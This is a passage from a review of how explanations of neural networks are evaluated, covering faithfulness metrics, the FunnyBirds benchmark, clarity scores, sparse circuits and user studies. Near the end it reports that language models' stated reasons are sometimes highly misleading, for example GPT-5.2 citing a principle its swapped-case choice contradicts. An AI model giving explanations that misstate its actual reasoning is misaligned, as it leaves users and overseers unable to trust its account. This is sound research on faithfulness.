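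These networks can also be used to test faithfulness metrics, since their explanations are known to be false. Several existing metrics rejected almost none of these explanations on at least one dataset. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and a green node, and the network labels it negative and gives the green node as the explanation. The explanation passes a metric that deletes only links, because the rule counts nodes and so the label never changes. It also passes a metric that deletes everything except the green node, because that leaves no red or blue nodes, and the rule labels a tie negative.

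The proposed alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the cited subgraph R, puts back different portions of the rest, and looks for the largest change in the output:

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here, e is the extractor, g is the classifier, and d measures the difference between two outputs. Putting back the two blue nodes without the red ones changes the example's classification to positive, so the explanation fails the test. With 50 tries per explanation, EST rejected about half or more of the false explanations wherever another metric had rejected almost none. EST can also reject a good explanation if a partial graph is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider missing a false explanation worse.

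They also found false explanations in networks that nobody had manipulated, although they had chosen training settings that favor small explanations. The three network designs are GSAT, SMGNN and DIR.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, colored graphs | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
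| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| DIR, film reviews | 82.5% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0% | 0% | The entire text |

The last row shows that EST, like sufficiency, can't catch an explanation that cites everything.

### Explaining the explanation

If a subgraph contains the evidence for a prediction, feeding it back into the same network should produce the same explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why this often fails. The extractor scores each link using information from its surroundings, some of which the first explanation has already weakened. On data with known explanations, the important links mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some unimportant links changed a lot.

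Tai and colleagues use the change to correct the scores. If m₁ and m₂ are a link's scores in the two rounds, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η at 1, a link that goes from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, and one that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and overtakes it.

The correction improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4 to 6 percent to the computation. Its effect on a faithfulness score was mixed. The classifier made its original prediction from the uncorrected scores, so it has to run again with the corrected ones before they can explain its output.

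Consistency doesn't rule out the green node either. Given only that node, the extractor finds a tie between red and blue and selects green again.

### An exact sum of learned concepts

Self-explaining neural networks don't select parts of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed them to resemble a simple weighted sum:

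f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each h is the score of a concept that the network learns without human labels, and each θ is a weight that another part of the network computes for this input. The explanation lists the scores and weights. The display illustrates each concept with the training images that score highest on it. For digits, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

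An exact sum is easy to achieve without explaining anything. A network could use one concept that always equals 1 and make its weight the output of an ordinary network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f shows how the output responds to each pixel, and J shows how each concept responds. The penalty is small if changing a pixel affects the output only through the concepts, at the stated weights. The constant concept would fail because it never responds to a pixel. Even with the penalty at its strongest setting, accuracy on MNIST was 98.7 percent, compared with 99.1 percent without it.

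One way to measure faithfulness is to set each concept's weight to zero, record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and correlate these falls with the concepts' relevance scores. The image stays intact, so the test avoids strange inputs. But, as with removing a prototype, the result follows mostly from the arithmetic that turns the weighted concepts into a prediction, so the test can't show whether a concept means what its example images suggest.

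Their stability measure looks for a nearby input x′ that changes the weights as much as possible relative to the concepts:

L(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low value is supposed to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. But the measure divides by the change in the concepts, so unstable concepts can lower the value. In this invented example, a slight change to an image reverses its two concept scores.

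| Image | Concept scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Altered | 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.1 and 2.0 | 2.01 |

The weights change by 0.1 and the concept scores by 1.13, a ratio of only 0.09. The explanation is very stable by this measure, even though a reader would now attribute the prediction to the opposite concept.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) produced such changes in real networks in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered the pixels of a handwritten 9, within a fixed limit, and brought its concept scores close to those of a 2 while keeping the label at 9. The weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concept scores were typically closer to those of some image from another class than an unaltered image's scores were to those of the nearest image in its own class.

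If the network classifies an image as a 9 even though its concept scores are nearly those of a 2, much of the difference must come from the weights. The network computes these weights from the image itself, so they can carry information about the label that the concepts don't show, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck.

The attack also worked on an earlier prototype network that compares whole digits with 15 learned examples. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterward, it was closest to a prototype 0, at 0.94, but the network still labeled it a 2. This network's weights are the same for every input, so its stability score is zero, the best possible, however much the attack changes the distances.

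### What "faithful by construction" covers

The design of these networks guarantees that the predictor received only the cited word or subgraph, or that the output is exactly the sum of the listed products. This guarantee covers only the last step, not how the network chose the word or what a concept score responds to. For example, when the selector keeps "The", the predictor did use only this word and its position, but a reader will take the explanation to mean that the word made the review sound positive, which is false.

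Testing only the predictor, with and without the cited evidence, mostly confirms what the design already guarantees. A more informative test is to change the original input and rerun the whole network, including the selector or the part that computes the concepts.

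## What can be tested where the right explanation is known?

One way to test whether a network relies on a bird's beak is to rerun it on a picture of the same bird without a beak. No such photograph exists, and painting over the beak creates an image unlike the training data, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the beak is missing. FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset by Hesse and colleagues, is designed to avoid this problem by using computer-drawn birds. Researchers can redraw a bird without its beak and include beakless birds in the training set.

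### Birds with removable parts

Each bird has a plain body and five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Hesse and colleagues designed three to nine versions of each part, giving 2,592 possible combinations, and randomly picked 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert correctly identified the species of 97.4 percent of the test birds.

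Half of the training images have a random number of parts removed, from none to all five. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so the training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. A part's estimated importance is how far the network's score for the correct species falls when that part is removed.

### From an explanation to five numbers

Heat maps score pixels and ProtoPNet displays boxes, so Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into one score per part. For a heat map, they add up the attributions inside the part's outline. For ProtoPNet, they multiply each prototype's similarity by its weight, assign the product to the area inside the prototype's box, and add up the results over the species' prototypes.

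The correctness test ranks the parts by these scores and by the measured drops, then computes the rank correlation. For five parts without ties,

ρ = 1 − (sum of D²)/20

where D is the difference between a part's two ranks. In this invented example, the network gives the complete bird 10 points for the correct species.

| Part | Points without it | Drop | Total attribution | Pixels | Attribution per 100 pixels |
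|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 6 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Wings | 7 | 3 | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| Tail | 8 | 2 | 30 | 500 | 6 |
| Eyes | 9 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Feet | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 250 | 4 |

The order by total attribution is wings, tail, beak, feet, eyes. The beak is two places away from its rank by drop, and every other part is one place away. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so ρ is 0.6. Hesse and colleagues average ρ over the test images and rescale it to (1 + ρ)/2, which would be 0.8 here. On this scale, 0.5 means no correlation.

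Completeness combines four checks on the parts that an explanation lists as important. The prediction should stay the same if only the listed parts remain and change if they are removed. The list should also include enough parts to identify the species. An explanation could do well on these three checks by listing every part, so the fourth, worth half of the completeness score, penalizes listing parts or background objects whose removal lowers the network's score by less than 5 percent.

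The contrastivity test compares explanations for two wrong species. Suppose the bird shares only its beak and tail with species A, and only its wings and feet with species B. The explanation for A should give the beak and tail more credit than the explanation for B does, and the wings and feet less. Random part scores would pass about half the time.

### Built-in explanations against post-hoc ones

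Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation. Twenty apply a post-hoc method to an ordinary network, and the other four use networks designed to be explained, including ProtoPNet, BagNet and a B-cos network.

BagNet separately classifies small patches of the image, here 33 by 33 pixels, and combines the results into a score for each species. Its heat map shows how much evidence each patch supplied.

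In a B-cos network, each unit multiplies the length of its input by a power of the cosine between the input and the unit's weights, so it responds strongly only to inputs that closely match those weights. For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a single table of weights. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives each pixel's contribution.

The table compares these three with some of the post-hoc results. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks. The integrated gradients method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

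| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness (ρ in brackets) | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 (0.38) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 (−0.52) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 (0.18) | 0.98 | 0.81 |

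BagNet has the highest mean of all 24. ProtoPNet has the lowest, apart from three combinations with LIME. Those three means are low only because Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a yes-or-no map, which doesn't supply part scores, and enter zeros for the two tests that need them. The B-cos network's mean is 0.01 higher than that of integrated gradients on ResNet-50. This difference is too small to rank the two, since retraining ResNet-50 changed the mean for integrated gradients by almost as much.

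ProtoPNet's correlation is negative, which is worse than random scores would give. The parts ranked most important in its explanations tended to be those whose removal mattered least. Because the dataset includes the exact outline of every part, Hesse and colleagues could also check the displayed patches directly. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype they supposedly resembled. About 26 percent touched no part of the bird, and 18.5 percent covered four or five parts.

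The scores of post-hoc methods depend heavily on the network. Grad-CAM's mean score is 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on a vision transformer, so it makes little sense to ask how faithful Grad-CAM is in general.

### Choices in the conversion

The boxes may explain some of ProtoPNet's poor result. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, argue that a similarity map, which gives every location its own score, reflects how ProtoPNet works better than a box does. Using the maps changed the scores enough for them to question the published conclusions. But Xu-Darme and colleagues found that enlarging the grid of similarities to make such a map can highlight the wrong pixels.

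Heat maps raise a similar question about whether to adjust for the size of a part. In the invented example, the wings rank first by total attribution partly because they have eight times as many pixels as the beak. Ranking the parts by attribution per pixel would match the measured drops and raise correctness from 0.8 to 1, without any change to the network or the heat map. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, suggest that not adjusting for size may have lowered their own correctness score, which was 0.72. But totals make sense if the attributions are supposed to add up to the network's score, because a part's total is then its contribution.

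Wolf and colleagues tested SIC, a network that compares an image with a few stored training images and uses B-cos units to trace each similarity back to pixels. SIC did better than the plain B-cos network and ProtoPNet on eight of nine measures, but BagNet scored 4 points higher than SIC on correctness and contrastivity.

*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 0.92 for ProtoFM, a prototype network built on a large pretrained image model. This is higher than any of the original 24 results, but it is not directly comparable with ProtoPNet's 0.48 because Turbé and colleagues converted the prototypes to part scores using a method similar to Opłatek and colleagues' method.

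Turbé and colleagues also tested PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network. Its prototypes matched the same kind of bird part very consistently, but it scored zero on contrastivity. They conclude that the prototypes often fail to highlight the features the network used. Guessing would score about a half, so a score of exactly zero is odd. The formula counts ties as failures, so PIP-Net may have produced the same part scores for both species.

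Researchers still use the benchmark for new designs, including the prototype network in *ProtoQuant* (2026) and the post-hoc method in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026). *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the same approach to artificial medical images and tests both prototype networks and a concept bottleneck model for correctness and contrastivity.

### What generated the data and what the model uses

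An answer key can record what determines the labels in the data or what determines the model's output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the two and argue that explanations should reflect what determines the model's output, even if the model relies on a misleading correlation.

Suppose the labels in an artificial dataset depend only on the beak, but birds with curved beaks nearly always have long tails. A network could use the tail alone and still predict the labels accurately. An explanation that cites the tail would correctly describe the network but be marked wrong by an answer key based on how the labels were generated. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a flaw in earlier artificial datasets.

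OpenXAI is an open-source collection of tests for post-hoc explanations of tabular data. Its artificial dataset has 5,000 points with 20 numerical features, arranged in well-separated clusters. In each cluster, a random selection of features determines the label. All the features are statistically independent, so none can stand in for another. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model must then rely on the features that produced the labels. This independence is unrealistic, because features in real data are usually correlated.

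The parts in FunnyBirds are correlated too, because each species has a fixed set of them. Most of the tests therefore judge an explanation against how the network responds when parts are removed. The exception is the completeness check, which uses sets of parts that identify a species by the design of the birds. Hesse and colleagues apply it only to correctly classified images, and they confirmed that a bird without any parts can't be classified better than chance. An accurate network must therefore use some identifying set of parts, but an explanation can get full credit for a different set from the one the network used.

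Models often fail to learn what a dataset's designer intended. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, added two yes-or-no features to a set of 240,000 records and arranged the labels so that the effect of one feature reversed when the other changed. Random forests learned the reversal in 82 percent of cases and small neural networks in 74 percent. In three other kinds of model, the effect almost always disappeared instead of reversing. For these models, an explanation showing a reversal would usually match the data but not what the model had learned.

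An answer key based on the data can still reveal faults in a model, as SUB's altered birds did for concept bottlenecks, but it can't always show where the fault lies. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses artificial images made from 16 patterns. Twelve appear in the rules that define the classes, and the other four are irrelevant. If an explanation cites an irrelevant pattern, either the network relied on that pattern or the explanation is false.

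### How far to trust the measured importances

Even a key taken from the model is an estimate. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the network as if it handled each part separately. This ignores interactions between parts, and the birds have a great deal of redundant evidence. Removing the tail, the part with the most versions, leaves four parts, and the chance that another of the 50 species shares all four is only about 14 percent. The chance is lower when any other part is removed. A network that had learned its training labels perfectly would therefore usually still identify the species with full confidence whichever single part was missing. The key records drops in the network's raw score, which might still occur, but they could be a poor guide to which parts the network needs.

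The assumption of separate parts suits BagNet especially well because BagNet processes small patches independently. Hesse and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its high score. Independent processing may be a real advantage, since it makes a network easier to describe with a heat map, but the test also measures importance in a way that favors BagNet.

How a part is removed also matters. Averaged over three networks, the effects of the dataset's own removals had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the effects of filling in the same parts from their surroundings or with background texture. There is a stronger case for using the dataset's own removals as the reference for judging explanations, because the training images include birds with parts missing in just this way. Still, the low correlation means that a part's importance depends partly on what replaces it.

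The way a key is defined can determine in advance which method scores best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to silhouettes, to sequences that trace a bird's outline, and to tables of numbers. For the tables, they defined a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature decreases by one hundredth of its range. This is almost the definition of a gradient, and plain gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the key, compared with 0.78 for the next best method. On silhouettes, where the key came from removing whole parts, gradients scored only 0.38. No method matched the key well on all three kinds of data.

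It is also uncertain how well results on drawn birds carry over to photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but their results barely changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They still recommend testing explanations on natural images too.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking of explanation methods can change between datasets. You's comparison tested RISE against DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference image back through the network. On FunnyBirds with filled-in parts, RISE had the higher correlation with the measured effects, 0.30 against 0.20. On ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT's correlation was higher, at 0.34 against 0.18 for RISE. The use of photographs may not be the only cause of the change, because the ImageNet test also divided images into 16 equal squares instead of meaningful parts.

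## Can clarity be scored without asking people?

Removing parts from drawn birds tests whether an explanation is true of the network, but not whether anyone understands it. Asking people is slow and expensive, so many researchers estimate clarity with a score computed from the network or its explanations. Each score depends on an assumption about what people find easy, for example that fewer items are easier to understand, or that a prototype is clearer if it always means the same thing.

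### Counting the items

Schlinge and colleagues measure the size of a prototype network in several ways. Global size is the number of prototypes with a nonzero weight for at least one class. Local size is the number of prototypes whose similarity score for a particular image is more than a tenth of the highest score. Sparsity is the share of weights in the last layer that are practically zero. The table gives results for ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a network whose classes share prototypes. NICO is a collection of animal photographs, divided here into ten classes.

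| Network | Accuracy, CUB | Global size, CUB | Sparsity, CUB | Local size, CUB | Local size, NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70% | 2,000 | 99.3% | 1,348 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67% | 205 | 96.0% | 168 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74% | 858 | 99.3% | 68 | 71 |

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net are equally sparse on CUB, but their local sizes differ by a factor of 20. Local size exaggerates the difference for a reader because it ignores the weights. ProtoPNet has 400,000 weights (2,000 prototypes for each of 200 species), and if 99.3 percent are zero, about 14 per species remain. A typical photograph activates 1,348 prototypes, but the score for any one species depends on only about 14. The cutoff for counting a prototype as responding is also low. If the best match scores 3.954, a prototype counts with a score of 0.395, which corresponds to a squared distance about a hundred times larger.

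PIP-Net has the largest local size of the three networks on NICO, but the smallest on the other datasets. Its local size is close to 70 on all four datasets that Schlinge and colleagues used, whereas they gave the other two networks only 50 prototypes each for NICO. The comparison therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the designer allowed.

Counting is less useful for attributions, since nearly every word or pixel gets some score. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the scores are spread. For n scores in increasing order,

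G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ)

If four words have scores of 0, 1, 1 and 8, G is 24/40, or 0.6. It is 0 if all four scores are equal and 0.75 if only one word has a nonzero score. But G is the same whichever word has the 8, so an explanation that singles out "the" looks as clear as one that singles out "dull". The formula "4·x₈₈₁₂ + x₃₁₀₇ ≥ 3" for film reviews would also do well on any measure of size because it has only two terms, but a short formula helps only if the reader knows what its terms mean.

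### One prototype, one meaning

Someone who learns that a prototype stands for a beak will expect it to stand for a beak in other photographs. Schlinge and colleagues test this expectation on CUB by recording which labeled body parts fall inside a prototype's highlighted region across the test photographs. Consistency was low for all three networks, though slightly higher for PIP-Net.

PIP-Net's original study had reported noticeably higher values for a similar measure called purity, but it considered only the ten training images closest to each prototype. Suppose a prototype matches 100 photographs. Its ten strongest matches are all beaks, and the other 90 are half beaks and half wings. Purity over the top ten is 100 percent, while over all the matches it is 55 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to users, because most of the explanations they see will involve ordinary matches. (Schlinge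 and colleagues also ran PIP-Net with a coarser grid than the original, which may have made its prototypes less precise.)

Stability scores are based on the assumption that small changes to a picture should not change its explanation. Schlinge and colleagues brighten each photograph slightly, blur it, compress it and add noise, then compare the prototypes' responses. If a similarity score drops from 4 to 3 and the best match moves two cells across the 7 by 7 grid, the prototype has a similarity change of 25 percent and a location change of 2. PIP-Net was the most stable network, as expected, since its training rewards it for assigning two altered versions of a patch to the same prototype.

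Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. In their own example pictures, however, they could often guess a prototype's meaning from one image but found that the closest training image suggested a different meaning. A network can evidently score best on most of these measures even when its prototypes are unclear to viewers.

The names of the scores can also mislead. In Monke and colleagues' ProtoScore benchmark, consistency refers to how much the prototypes differ between training runs, not whether each prototype keeps its meaning from image to image. ProtoScore covers seven of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties and adds two more, which concern how well the prototypes represent the data and how well the network organizes its internal space. It rates each property from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings, so a high score for compactness can offset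 a low one for correctness. Monke and colleagues leave out properties that depend on the user, and they recommend ProtoScore for choosing which explanations to test on people, not as a replacement for those tests.

### Consistency without part labels

Part labels can make a clear concept look inconsistent. A concept for yellow feathers, for example, has a single meaning but might match a crown in one photograph and a belly in another. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by using DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that tends to give similar lists of numbers to regions that look alike.

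FaCT is an image network made of B-cos layers, with a sparse autoencoder in the middle. The autoencoder rewrites the network's internal values as a combination of a few concepts from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only these concepts, and the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score. The concepts have no names, so it is an open question whether people can recognize them.

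The C²-score measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images:

consistency = Σ S_I · S_J · cos(E_I, E_J)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images. E_I is the average DINOv2 list for the region of image I that activated the concept, and S_I is that image's share of the concept's total activation. Suppose three images have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two regions have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.1. Consistency is then 2 × (0.135 + 0.02 + 0.006), or about 0.32. Three identical regions would score 0.62, because the formula leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

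The final score averages this over the concepts and subtracts the consistency of random regions. The subtraction makes comparisons between shared and single-class concepts fairer, because random regions score almost zero across all kinds of images but about 0.40 within a single class. In one comparison, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, while the internal channels of an ordinary B-cos network scored 0.09.

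Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then surveyed 38 volunteers, who each rated 46 sets of ten images from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent the concept was. The sets covered 200 FaCT concepts and 60 ordinary channels. Each FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without highlights on the region that activated it, and no volunteer saw both versions of the same concept. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels. For concepts from late layers, every volunteer's ratings had a positive rank correlation with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 volunteers.

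This is good evidence that the score tracks people's impressions. But the instructions told the volunteers to look for a single recognizable pattern, which is nearly what the score measures, and the volunteers never had to use a concept to predict anything. They also saw only the ten images that activated each concept most, while the score used the top 5 percent. A concept that responds to beaks when it activates most strongly and to wings otherwise could seem clear to the volunteers and also score well.

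The highlights raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point, but the published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlights. Only about four people rated each version, so some of those averages were probably low by chance, and a second group would have rated those concepts higher even without highlights.

### Two scores that disagree about the same concepts

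Besides the six models with labeled concepts, Alshami and colleagues tested five that discover their own concepts. A discovered concept is polysemantic if it has several meanings, such as when it responds to both wheels and faces. The benchmark measures this in two ways, both starting from the 15 images that activate the concept most.

For the concept polysemantic entropy, which other researchers proposed in 2025, a language model that can process images describes the highlighted part of each image in a short phrase. After similar phrases have been merged into n groups,

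entropy score = −Σ q · log q / log n

where q is each group's share of the phrases. A score near 0 suggests one meaning, and 1 means that the phrases are spread evenly over the groups. The result depends heavily on the merging. If 15 pictures of car wheels produce "wheel", "tire", "rim", "hubcap" and "spokes" three times each, and these remain separate groups, the score is 1. Fifteen unrelated objects would also get 1.

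Alshami and colleagues' alternative, the visual polysemanticity score, uses no words. It sorts the DINOv2 lists for the 15 highlighted regions into between two and six clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. For each region,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75. If the best clustering has an average silhouette above a chosen threshold, the concept counts as polysemantic. A model's score is the share of its concepts that do.

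All five models are highly polysemantic by the entropy score, with CFM and MSAE among the worst. But these two are the best by the clustering score, under which most of their concepts have one meaning.

Alshami and colleagues trust the clustering score because it agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found these models' concepts mostly clear. But they introduced it after noticing that the entropy score contradicted those studies, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the clustering score. Some of these researchers also helped develop three of the five models, although one of the three, DN-CBM, has a poor clustering score.

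They later ran a better test, in which 45 people judged 60 concepts. The rank correlation with people's judgments was 0.51 for the clustering score and 0.18 for the entropy score. The reported p-values don't fit these figures. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance, so with equal samples the stronger correlation must have the smaller p-value. The paper gives 0.023 for the stronger correlation and 0.002 for the weaker. With 60 concepts, the values should be roughly 0.00003 and 0.18. Either there is an error or the two correlations come from different samples, which would make them hard to compare.

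The clustering score can also count a concept as having one meaning when its 15 regions have nothing in common, because such regions may form no distinct clusters. Results on a collection of everyday scenes suggest that this may affect D-CBM. The models MSAE and D-CBM had almost the same share of polysemantic concepts, 39 and 38 percent. But the average similarity between a concept's highlighted regions was 0.35 for MSAE and only 0.19 for D-CBM, so some of D-CBM's concepts may have no clear meaning.

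Alshami and colleagues also report that all the models look monosemantic at strict thresholds. This is weak evidence, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of concepts that count as polysemantic. At the low threshold of 0.10, the share of polysemantic concepts on everyday scenes ranged from 33 to 65 percent. The clustering score was chosen partly to agree with people's judgments, and a separate study has since given it some support. It is more useful alongside a measure of similarity, which the benchmark also includes.

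### The smallest circuit that does the task

A size score would be more meaningful if it applied only to explanations that work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, apply this condition to language models designed to be readable. At OpenAI, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron has few connections, which leaves fewer paths to trace.

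Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of internal units and the connections between them) that could reach a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value. The clarity score is the average number of connections in the 20 circuits, and lower is better.

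The fixed loss ties clarity to faithfulness. A circuit can't get a better score by leaving out connections that the task needs, because its loss would then be too high. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether it is necessary, and found that removing it while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

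Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", since a small circuit could consist of units that nobody understands. They therefore chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. One circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, where the average becomes diluted. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than a low connection count, although the people who understood the circuit were the experts who had built the model.

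Some units had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others had it only within the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

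### A language model in place of the user

Researchers can also use a language model to test whether an explanation is usable. In automated simulatability, the language model takes the user's place and predicts another model's output, once with the explanation and once without it. The assumption is that explanations that help a language model will also help people.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this method on a related kind of explanation, the reasons that language models write for their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is

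normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across 18 models, including leading ones from early 2026, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening, but when the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men.

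To test how much of the gain depends on a model explaining its own answers, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average gain for each model family fell only slightly, from 30–36 percent to 28–33 percent, so most of the gain does not require the model's own explanation. The models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that they contain some additional information about how the models reach their answers.

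The predictors were all language models, so these results don't show that the same explanations would help people. A language model might use a list of 500 concept scores well when a person would be overwhelmed by it, or it might already know too much about a subject to benefit from an explanation that a novice would need. The choice of predictor also matters, since Mayne and colleagues found that smaller open models were more likely to change their prediction when the question changed. To validate the method, researchers would have to give people and language models the same explanations and prediction task, and check whether the explanations that help one group most also help the other.

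## Do the explanations help people judge or predict the model?

Suppose a network misclassifies a Brewer's sparrow as a clay-colored sparrow, and a person sees its explanation. The correct answer is "Brewer's" if the person is asked to name the bird, but "clay-colored" if they are asked to predict the network's output. A faithful explanation should make the output easier to predict, but it can make the bird harder to name because it presents the network's evidence for the wrong species. Tomczyk and colleagues scored the two answers separately in their pilot study of IsoPartFormer. Many studies set only one of these tasks, which limits what their results can show.

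| What people do | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | They find it clear or convincing | Whether they understood it, and whether it is true of the network |
| Accept or reject one prediction | They can tell right predictions from wrong ones | Whether they used the explanation or their own knowledge |
| Choose the correct prediction among several | The explanation for the correct class stands out | Whether they know why the network preferred its own answer |
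| Predict the network's output | They can anticipate the network on inputs like these | Whether they would notice its errors |
| Do a real task with the network's help | They decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone | Whether they understood the network or just deferred to it |

### How many papers ask people at all

Fewer than 1 percent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team found 18,254 papers on the subject in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 papers, and 128 of them, or 0.7 percent of the total, had tested an explanation with people.

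The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their published list of search phrases leaves out "user study", a common name for such a test. *Position*, a paper that calls for better user studies, analyzes 607 explainable AI papers that include user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Nauta and colleagues' figure was 22 percent, but they counted only papers that introduced a method at a leading conference. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring their figure to only 7 percent. Tests with people are evidently uncommon, but a keyword search can't support a figure as precise as "fewer than 1 percent".

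Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part in their studies. Many asked participants only something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one.

### HIVE: 950 people and four kinds of explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. It compares Grad-CAM's post-hoc heat maps with the built-in explanations of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. All four methods explained predictions on CUB, and the two that produce heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, also explained predictions on ImageNet.

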